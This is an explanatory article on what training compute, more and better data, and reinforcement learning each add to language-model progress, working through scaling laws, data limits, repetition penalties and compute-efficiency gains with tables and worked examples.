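# Compute, Data and Reinforcement Learning: What Each Adds to AI Progress

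## What is being compared, and how returns are measured

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from everything that came before it. These pieces are called tokens, and three English words make about four of them, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). The predictions depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. A developer can build a better model in three main ways. It can use more computation, or "compute", for training, find or make better text, or use reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to high scores. All three methods cost money, and the returns on each affect how fast AI will improve.

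### One model from start to finish

Leading AI companies publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes nearly everything, so its Olmo 3 is a useful example. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a version with 32 billion parameters that took about 56 days to train on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. They estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour.

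Pretraining took up most of that time. The model was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly natural text (text written by people), such as web pages and scientific papers. Two short stages followed, which also trained the model to predict the next token. The first, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and factual question-answering. The second used 100 billion tokens of longer material so that the model could handle long inputs. The midtraining mix already included synthetic text (text written by a model), such as "thinking traces", the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

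The result is the base model, which continues text well but is bad at following requests. Post-training fixes this, and for Olmo 3 it took about nine days. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, many of them synthetic. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. RL comes last and trains the model on graded tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing code that must pass tests. Each complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. When people then use the model, every answer it generates uses further compute, called inference compute.

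### Counting the compute

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. To estimate the FLOPs of a training run, researchers use a rule that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out. To process one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs 2N FLOPs. Training then has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which costs about twice as much again, 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for D tokens:

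C ≈ 6ND

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the approximation with a detailed count for six models and found that the two agreed closely, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. For Olmo 3's pretraining, the approximation gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 10²⁴ FLOPs.

Compute for the other stages can be counted the same way. Answering users takes only 2N per token, so its total compute exceeds that of pretraining once the model has generated more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For RL, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N per token for generating the rollout, 2N for running a reference model over it for comparison, and 6N for the training update, for a total of 10N per rollout token.

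But FLOPs can be a misleading measure of RL. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the RL trainer for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 processed about 18.7 billion tokens. At 10N FLOPs per token, that is 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or around 0.6 percent of pretraining, though this estimate leaves out any rollouts the team discarded before the update. In chip-hours, preference tuning and RL together took about 97,000, which is nearly 9 percent of the 1.12 million used for everything before them. Rollouts are generated one token at a time, and the chips that update the model sat idle for about three quarters of the run while waiting for them. *mSFT* (2026) puts post-training at 0.3 to 0.5 percent of total FLOPs for the earlier OLMo 2 models, but comparing that with the 9 percent doesn't show that the share has grown twentyfold, because much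 of the difference could come from the change of unit.

### The compute-optimal law

For a fixed budget C, the 6ND rule forces a choice between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters to find the best split. They judged each by its loss, the average error in predicting text. The usual measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2, in natural-log units, corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 percent on the right token; lower is better. Their formula for it is:

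L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor with unlimited text would have, because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model and shrinks as parameters are added. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training text and shrinks as tokens are added. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to their results, and α and β set how quickly the penalties fall.

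The published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and fit the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding added to the error. Their values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The correction lowers the implied number of training tokens per parameter from about 70 to about 20, which agrees with the original team's two other methods. The standard error on B is still 1,293, so predictions from the formula are not reliable to the third decimal place.

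DeepMind tested the idea by training a model, Chinchilla, on about the same compute as its earlier Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and had over four times the text. With the corrected constants the formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

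Gopher was trained on too little text, and its extra parameters could not make up for that. Chinchilla's two penalties are nearly equal, which is roughly what these exponents predict for a compute-optimal split (the one with the lowest loss for the budget). If the budget then grows tenfold, parameters and tokens should each grow about 3.2 times.

For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had instead advised making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. That advice changed when larger experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to increasing model size and tokens in equal proportion. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, later found that the two teams disagreed mostly because Kaplan and colleagues had used small models and left vocabulary-related parameters out of their count.

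The rule of twenty tokens per parameter minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, but, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, it ignores the cost of running the model. A developer who expects heavy use will spend extra on training to get a small model that is cheap to serve. Olmo 3's larger version was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. *Skaling* (2026) tests a variant of the Hoffmann formula that, in most cases, predicts unseen training runs with smaller errors, but the Hoffmann form remains the common reference point.

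### Three yardsticks

Loss is the steadiest measure. It falls smoothly as models grow, so researchers can fit curves to small training runs and extrapolate to larger ones. They often convert loss to bits per byte of text to compare models that split text into tokens differently. But a fall in loss is hard to interpret. On a collection of web pages, Chinchilla scored 0.667 bits per byte against Gopher's 0.691, an improvement of 3.5 percent, and the practical value of that improvement is not obvious. Loss is also a poor measure of gains from RL, which rewards models for completing tasks. A model can get much better at those tasks without predicting web pages any better.

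Benchmark scores come closer to what people want. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6 percent right and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics, where it got 32 percent and Gopher got 37. Researchers usually judge RL by benchmarks too. Morrison and colleagues report that RL raised Olmo 3's scores by 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction-following and 5 to 6 on complex reasoning, compared with the model after preference tuning. But five points on one test may be far harder to gain than five on another, and when a model is already near a test's maximum score, even a large improvement hardly changes its result.

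The compute-efficiency gain is a common scale for comparing different improvements. Epoch AI, a research institute, explains in a February 2026 essay that the gain is how far an improvement shifts the curve of capability against training compute to the left. If the new recipe needs a third of the compute to reach the same score, the gain is 3x.

On a hypothetical benchmark, the score rises by 10 points whenever training compute triples. A developer then finds a better way to filter its training text, which raises the score as much as tripling compute would, a gain of 3x.

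| Training compute (FLOPs) | Old recipe | New recipe | Effective compute, new recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁴ | 50 | 60 | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 60 | 70 | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 9 × 10²⁴ | 70 | 80 | 27 × 10²⁴ |

Every score has moved one row up. The last column shows effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gains. This is how much compute the old recipe would have needed to do as well. Gains multiply, so if the developer also triples its actual compute, effective compute rises ninefold and the score goes up by 20 points.

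The table holds only if the new curve runs parallel to the old one, and often it does not. Epoch AI cites an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The gain was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶, so a figure for the gain from such an improvement is meaningful only at a stated scale.

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can make gains in effective compute look larger than they are. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities using about 3 percent of the compute, but this gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also does not make the student better than the teacher, so a developer at the frontier, with no better model to copy, cannot use it to get thirty times the effective compute.

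### Why the levers are hard to separate

Progress credited to data can also depend on compute, because making data increasingly means running models. The Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million chip-hours to generate synthetic post-training data and filter out RL tasks that were too easy. The chips were older and weaker, so these hours are not comparable with the H100 hours above, but the energy use is roughly comparable. Morrison and colleagues estimate that the data generation emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide and that all the final training runs for both model sizes emitted 647 tonnes. Both figures assume the same emissions per kilowatt-hour, so by this measure the team used slightly more energy preparing the data than training the released models. Counting only training FLOPs would attribute the whole benefit to better data and omit the compute used to produce it.

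Finding out which data are better also takes compute. Excluding data generation, 82 percent of the chip-hours used for Olmo 3 went to experiments, failed runs and the like. For midtraining and mixing data sources, the share was 97.5 percent. Counting only the final run therefore understates the compute that curated text requires.

RL also blurs the line between compute and data. Once a grader has scored a rollout, which is text the model has written, it serves as a training example, so RL is partly a way of turning compute into data. RL's results also depend on earlier training. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and thinking traces into midtraining to lay the groundwork for post-training, so some of what RL later achieves is due to the earlier choice of text. An experimenter can remove one ingredient and measure the drop in performance, but if two ingredients depend on each other,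 the drops will add up to more than the total gain, and no division of the credit is uniquely right.

### The question, stated precisely

What does the next tenfold increase in each lever buy, with the others held fixed, and what does it buy when they grow too?

For pretraining compute, a tenfold increase means ten times the FLOPs. If the text is fixed, the extra compute has to go into a larger model or repeated passes over the same data, and either helps only up to a point. For data, a tenfold increase can mean ten times the tokens of a given quality. Quality has no natural unit, so improvements in it have to be measured by the gain in compute efficiency. For RL, a tenfold increase can mean ten times the compute on the same tasks or ten times the tasks, and these may have very different returns.

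A developer dividing next year's budget needs to know what each input adds when the others are fixed, or nearly fixed. A forecaster mostly needs to know what each adds when all of them grow, as they have in practice. Our World in Data reports that since 2010 training compute has doubled about every six months, while the datasets of language models have tripled each year. Because the inputs have risen together for over a decade, the record of released models cannot be used to isolate the effect of any one input. Experiments that change one input at a time give the developer better evidence, but they nearly always use models much smaller than the ones people care about.

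## Estimating what more compute buys when the data stay fixed

Suppose a developer has used all the text it can get but still has money for chips. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the extra compute can only go toward a larger model, which shrinks the size penalty A/N^α but leaves the data penalty B/D^β unchanged. However large the model becomes, its loss stays above E + B/D^β. Only more text, or a better way of learning from the same text, can lower that floor.

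### The floor under the loss

Chinchilla shows how soon the floor begins to matter. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, its size and data penalties start nearly equal, at 0.081 and 0.075. The table below shows the effect of three successive tenfold increases in its compute. In the middle column, all the new compute goes into parameters, and in the last column, parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion.

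| Increase in compute | Fall in loss, text fixed | Fall in loss, text grows too |
|---|---|---|
| First tenfold | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| Second tenfold | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| Third tenfold | 0.009 | 0.023 |

The first tenfold increase in compute on fixed text gives 85 percent of the improvement it would have given with fresh text, so a developer would hardly notice the shortage. The third gives about 40 percent, and all later increases combined can lower the loss by only another 0.007.

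How much a model can gain from more compute on the same data depends on its starting point. Olmo 3 is small for the amount of text it trained on, and the same formula gives it a size penalty of 0.107 and a data penalty of 0.046. The constants come from DeepMind's text and fit Olmo 3's text only roughly. Still, even without new data, a model like this has more to gain from extra parameters than Chinchilla had.

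One can also state the floor in tokens, by asking how much less text a model of unlimited size would need to match a compute-optimal one. Start with the compute-optimal model, add 1 percent to its parameters and take 1 percent off its tokens. Compute, 6ND, stays about the same. The size penalty falls by α percent of itself and the data penalty rises by β percent of itself. At the best split these two changes must cancel, since otherwise the swap (or its reverse) would lower the loss. So:

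α × size penalty = β × data penalty

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reaches the same condition by calculus. It means that the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data penalty. Now let the parameters grow without limit. The size penalty vanishes, and the data penalty can rise by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss is back where it started. Because the data penalty is proportional to 1/D^β, the number of tokens can shrink by a factor of:

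(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

| Step | Published exponents | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | 0.34 and 0.28 | 0.348 and 0.366 |
| 1 + β/α | 1.82 | 2.05 |
| 1/β | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| Reduction in tokens | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |

A, B and E drop out, so the uncertainty in the estimate of B doesn't affect the result. The unrounded exponents that Hoffmann's team left in their paper's source files, 0.3392 and 0.2849, also give 8.5. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits the Chinchilla runs and gets exponents of 0.351 and 0.459, which give 6.2. The essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the factor at about 10, which is a little high for a compute-optimal model. For a model in Olmo 3's position, the same calculation gives about 27, because so much of its loss comes from its small size.

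For Chinchilla, then, even infinite compute would only reduce the data needed from 1.4 trillion tokens to something like 190 billion. Nobody can check that estimate directly, and the formula comes from models smaller than Chinchilla. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) points out that researchers calibrated today's scaling laws, including this one, on plentiful text and a single pass over it. Developers who run short of text will not train that way, so the real minimum depends on how much text exists and how well they can reuse it.

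### How much text there is

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that, on current trends, developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they kept training small models on very large amounts of text. The estimate covers only text good enough to train on. It already allows for some repetition, so multiplying 300 trillion by four because a model can train on the same text four times would count the benefit of repetition twice.

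Earlier forecasts of this kind have been too pessimistic. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) started from a 2022 projection that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, but training sets kept growing after that year. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, its open model family of 2025, compared with 5.5 trillion for Olmo 3's pretraining. *The data black hole* gives a range of tens to hundreds of trillions for frontier models but cites no source. These counts are also hard to compare with the stock of text, because they can include repeated text, synthetic text and private data.

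Growth rates matter more than levels. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If parameters and tokens share each increase equally, as the compute-optimal rule suggests, fourfold compute requires twice the tokens. A developer that started from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens and doubled every year would need 288 trillion in 2028, about Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock of text. If that estimate were off by a factor of two, the date would move by only a year.

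Text is already scarce for some purposes. Muennighoff and colleagues note that most languages have several orders of magnitude less text than English. Developers also shrink their supply when they filter for quality, for example by keeping only the best tenth of their web pages.

### What repeated text is worth

The cheapest remedy is to use the same text again. To measure what that is worth, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of passes over the data. They replaced D in the Hoffmann formula with an effective amount of data, D':

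D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. D' is the amount of fresh text that would have been worth as much. R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and the fit put it at 15.4, which means that each repeat is worth about 6 percent less than the one before. With 10 trillion unique tokens the formula gives:

| Passes over the text | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
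|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37.3 trillion |
| 40 | 400 trillion | 151.7 trillion |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 163.9 trillion |

Training for four passes over the same text is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. In the experiments, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens. Going from 4 passes to 40 takes ten times the compute and roughly quadruples the effective data.

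The figure for 40 passes overstates the benefit, though. After too many passes, a model overfits. It learns peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to new text, and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues removed most runs in which this happened before fitting their formula, reasoning that a developer can always stop training when the loss stops falling. The loss their formula predicts can therefore level off but never rise, and they report that the formula badly underestimates the loss of models trained for 44 passes.

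Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept those failures in. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes, and then split the effect of repetition in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

The data penalty now treats each repeated token as if it were fresh. The last term is a repetition penalty, which grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model and shrinks as unique text is added. In their main experiments δ came out at 1.675, so doubling the repeats multiplies the penalty by 3.2. Doubling the parameters multiplies it by 2.5. For a model of 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the fitted constants give:

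| Passes | Data penalty | Repetition penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 1.406 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.033 | 0.810 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.135 | 0.713 |
| 16 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 0.914 |

This model does best with about eight passes over the text. Sixteen passes take twice as much compute and produce a worse model. With a billion parameters and the same text, the best number of passes is three or four, according to the formula.

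The new formula fits much better than the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, accounting for 99 percent of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58 percent. On the Muennighoff team's own runs, the figures are 96 and 87 percent. In a harder test, Lovelace and colleagues used each formula to choose the best model for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, then trained it. The plain Hoffmann formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data, the Muennighoff formula gave 950 million and seven, and the new formula gave 2.2 billion and three. The three models had perplexities of 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7, respectively. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

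This contradicts the earlier work's practical advice to add passes faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the constants that Muennighoff's team borrowed from DeepMind's runs. When they fitted the constants to the team's own single-pass runs instead, the advice reversed. But Muennighoff's team had also tested its advice directly, using 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and 25 billion unique tokens. It got a better loss from a model 27 percent smaller than the Hoffmann formula gives, trained for correspondingly more passes. The refit does not change that result, and the run used about 300 times the compute of the largest test by Lovelace and colleagues. Whether a frontier developer short of text should favour more passes or more parameters is still open.

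The exact shape of the penalty is also uncertain. Fitting the older runs gave a δ of 1.04, which makes the penalty nearly linear. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that a more flexible version of the curve better predicted results at repetition counts left out of the fit. Both formulas predict that a few passes over the data are well worth the compute. They diverge at around ten passes, where the one that allows for overfitting deserves more trust.

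### Getting more from the same text

If overfitting limits how many times data can usefully be repeated, training methods that resist overfitting should raise that limit. The standard method is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so that a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it away from zero. Developers usually set its strength at 0.1. When Lovelace and colleagues set it at 1.0, the repetition penalty fell by about 70 percent.

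Stronger weight decay makes a model worse if it reads the text only once, so it helps only when text is scarce relative to compute. With 250 million unique tokens, the formula gave a crossover of about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, above which stronger weight decay produces the better model. At three times that budget, the model with stronger weight decay had a perplexity of 20.3, against 23.1 for the standard one. A developer who used only the standard setting would have concluded that more compute had almost stopped helping.

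Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. They first took the usual approach of making more passes over the data and adding parameters, and chose the best combination. Loss stopped improving at 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay separately for each model size, and loss fell smoothly as the models grew. The best setting for the largest models was over thirty times the usual one.

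The other method was ensembling, which meant training several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. Several small models beat one large model with the same total number of parameters, once that total was large enough. One theory is that each model learns a different subset of the useful patterns in the text.

Kim and colleagues compared the methods by working out how many times more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. They call this ratio data efficiency.

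| Method | Best loss | Data efficiency at unlimited size | Data efficiency of the best models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Tuned weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The losses in the last two rows are extrapolated to unlimited model size and, for the ensembles, to an unlimited number of models. The final column is more reliable because its 3.75 comes from an actual ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

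An ensemble takes a lot of compute to use because every answer requires running all its members. Distillation removes much of that computation. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a single new model of the same size on that text and the original data. The new model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

The work reports a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency for further training on mathematics. The team trained eight copies of an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and averaged their predictions. This ensemble averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics benchmarks, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. The comparison favors the ensemble because the run on 73 billion tokens kept its original settings. On the small dataset, about half of the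 ensemble's gain over those settings came from using smaller batches and repeated passes in a single model. Weight decay did not help in this case.

The fivefold gain and the sevenfold floor are measured from different baselines. The floor calculation starts with a compute-optimal model trained once on its text, and estimates what unlimited parameters would add. Kim and colleagues start with a model that is already as large, and trained on as many repetitions of the text, as the standard recipe can support. Their gain comes from changing the recipe, which lowers the floor itself. But multiplying five by seven would be wrong, because their baseline already includes part of the benefit of size counted in the floor calculation.

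If the fivefold gain held at the frontier, it would cover a little over two years of growth in the need for text, assuming that need doubles annually. Kim and colleagues predict that it will hold, because the loss curves for the three methods fall at nearly the same rate as text is added. They fitted those curves to only four dataset sizes, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and Qwen3's training set is more than 20,000 times larger than the biggest of them. Some gain is credible, since two groups independently found that heavy weight decay makes repeated training effective, but the factor of five could easily shrink or grow at that scale.

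Developers can also use a model to rewrite their existing documents. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting kept helping a model with 3 billion parameters after plain repetition had begun to harm it.

### Whether pretraining stalled

Many people came to believe in 2025 that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile, well before developers had run out of text. Their main evidence was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February as its largest model so far. It did not reason at length before answering, and OpenAI's much cheaper o3-mini, which did, easily beat it on competition mathematics. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had taken far more than the one before. OpenAI has not published the training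 compute for either model.

According to a September 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, OpenAI had found that reasoning-focused post-training could greatly improve a smaller model for a modest amount of compute. Doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required more chips and more time for experiments, and competitors were close behind, so OpenAI put the effort into a smaller model. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with the next generation, once OpenAI had scaled up post-training and had more chips.

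On this account, the return on pretraining may not have changed. Suppose that gaining ten points on some benchmark through a larger pretraining run cost $100 million last year and costs the same this year. If RL now provides the same gain for $20 million, a sensible developer moves its money to RL. An outsider who sees only the models will notice that pretraining runs have stopped growing and may conclude that larger runs no longer improve models. When the cheap gains from RL run out, the developer goes back to larger pretraining runs, where ten points still cost $100 million.

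Showing that the return itself had worsened would require large runs whose loss was higher than the trend from smaller runs predicted. Leading companies don't publish their losses, so the best public tests come from open projects. One of these, Marin, released a series of language models called Delphi in 2026. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a model with 25 billion parameters, trained on 628 billion tokens using about 10²³ FLOPs, and cites the project's write-up, titled "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit". If that model is the one 300 times past the fit, the largest runs used in the fit took around 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

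A forecast published in advance is stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterward, because researchers can choose a curve that happens to pass through the last point. Marin also published a forecast in advance, predicting a loss of 2.252 before it trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (here 16 billion of 129 billion). The finished model's loss was lower than predicted (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*).

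Other attempts have gone less well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Hoffmann formula to smaller runs and tested it on larger ones. The predictions were poor, and they got worse as the gap in compute widened. This may be compatible with the Delphi result, because the Delphi recipe forecasts only compute-optimal runs, where model size and the amount of text are balanced, while the Hoffmann formula has to cover every combination of the two. A developer can probably trust a careful forecast for a balanced run, but the formula is weakest for a very large model trained on too little text, which is the case the floor calculation describes.

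Delphi is good evidence against a stall in the strict sense, where loss stops falling as predicted, but only up to 10²³ FLOPs, about a tenth of the compute for Olmo 3's pretraining. A run on 628 billion tokens also uses far less than the available text, so it tests compute and data growing together. The loss curve has always flattened. In the Chinchilla example, even with ample text, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by about two thirds as much as the previous one. A company can therefore find the next increase poor value even when loss falls as predicted.

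Larger models released since then provide only limited evidence about the effect of size. *The data black hole* puts current frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, nearly thirty times the size of GPT-3, again without citing a source. If that is right, developers are still making models larger. But the newest models have also had the most post-training, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of an improvement came from the larger base model. A clean test would put a large and a small base model through the same post-training, with RL tuned for each.

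The return on pretraining could still get worse as text runs short. A forecast on the forum LessWrong, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, assumes that the largest model of 2028 will have a quarter of the text it would ideally use, and that a model of 2031, with 11 times the pretraining compute, will have a fifteenth. By its estimate, the step from 2028 to 2031 will be about 1.5 times smaller than the step from 2026 to 2028. This is one forecaster's informal estimate, but it is consistent with the numbers on repetition. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, it would take a little over four passes through the text to make up for a fourfold shortage and about 38 to make up for a fifteenfold one, which is close to the 44 at which their own models failed.

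## Measuring what better data is worth in compute

Developers who cannot get much more text can still improve the text they have, for example by removing spam and duplicates or by training a small model to select the documents most worth keeping. Researchers express the benefit as a compute-efficiency gain.

### Reading the gain off two curves

Researchers use benchmarks to compare models trained on different corpora, because benchmarks do not change with the corpus, though they are noisier than loss. Comparing each model's loss on held-out text from its own corpus doesn't show which corpus is the better training material, since some text is easier to predict. Tidy encyclopedia articles, for example, give a lower loss than forum posts. Measuring both models' loss on a third text favours the model whose corpus more closely resembles that text.

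They train models on both corpora at several compute budgets and keep the rest of the recipe the same. At each budget they try several model sizes and keep the best, because otherwise a corpus could lose only because its model was the wrong size. Then they plot score against compute for each corpus, choose a score that the old corpus reached, and find the smallest budget at which the new corpus reached it too. The ratio of the two budgets is the compute-efficiency gain. Some hypothetical results:

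| Training compute (FLOPs) | Score, old corpus | Score, new corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 30 | 34 |
| 10¹⁸ | 36 | 42 |
| 10¹⁹ | 42 | 49 |

Reaching a score of 42 takes 10¹⁹ FLOPs of training on the old corpus and 10¹⁸ on the new one, so the gain is 10x. Reaching 36 takes 10¹⁸ FLOPs on the old corpus and about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ on the new one (interpolated between its first two points), so the gain is only 5.6x.

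Hernandez and Brown made the same kind of comparison for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019.

### Six years of public data and public recipes

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, applied the method to language models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public corpus. A recipe is the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the learning-rate schedule and similar choices. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a trained classifier.

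They trained combinations of the two at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, choosing the best model size each time and tuning the learning rate. Every model used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and processed at most 2,048 tokens at once. They tested the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the change of corpus reduced the compute needed to reach the same result by a factor of 12.0, and the change of recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Training on the 2025 corpus took about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to match what training on the 2019 corpus achieved with 10¹⁹. Over six years, these gains average 1.51x a year from data and 1.24x a year from recipes.

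Patel and Han also trained all 49 pairs of recipe and corpus once each at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. They then predicted each pair's score by adding one number for its recipe and one for its corpus. This simple sum explained 88 percent of the variance in scores. The other 12 percent covers noise as well as any interaction between recipe and corpus, so they concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. (The 88 percent is not data's share of progress, though it is easy to misread that way.)

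Their compute figures suggest more overlap than that. If the two gains were fully independent in compute terms, they would multiply to 44x. When Patel and Han compared the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair, they got 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. If both separate gains start from the 2019 pair, the credit for that 15x depends on which change comes first:

| Order of the changes | Gain from data | Gain from recipe |
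|---|---|---|
| New corpus first, then new recipe | 12.0x | 1.2x |
| New recipe first, then new corpus | 4.1x | 3.7x |

Data contribute more than recipes in both orders, but only narrowly in the second. The geometric mean across the two orders is about 7x for data and a little over 2x for recipes. One possible reason for the overlap is that the 2025 pair reaches the target score at a very small budget, where each improvement may be worth less.

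How the corpora rank depends heavily on the benchmark. The Pile, a corpus that mixes web pages with scientific papers, code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that patents and code do little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test would probably have ranked the corpora differently.

Scale is a bigger worry, since 10¹⁹ FLOPs is about a hundred-thousandth of what Olmo 3's pretraining used. Patel and Han think filtering may help large models less. Every bad document uses up some of a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can train on many of them and still learn from the rest. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to repeat it dozens of times, well past the point where repetition starts to do harm.

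But corpus size would also matter more in a larger run. By the rule of twenty tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repetition. Olmo 3's pretraining would have needed around 600 passes over OpenWebText. At that scale the 2019 corpus would be nearly useless, and the measured gain from newer data could be far more than 12x, mostly because the newer corpus has more text.

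Some evidence comes from larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of web corpora at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs. Most of the older corpora were within 3x of one another, while the team that ran the comparison claimed 10x for its own new one. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes informally guesses that better data accounts for 8x of the roughly 600-fold reduction in cost between GPT-2 and nanochat, a small open model that matches it. About tenfold over six or seven years is therefore a reasonable figure for better public text, at least on tests of general knowledge and easy reasoning.

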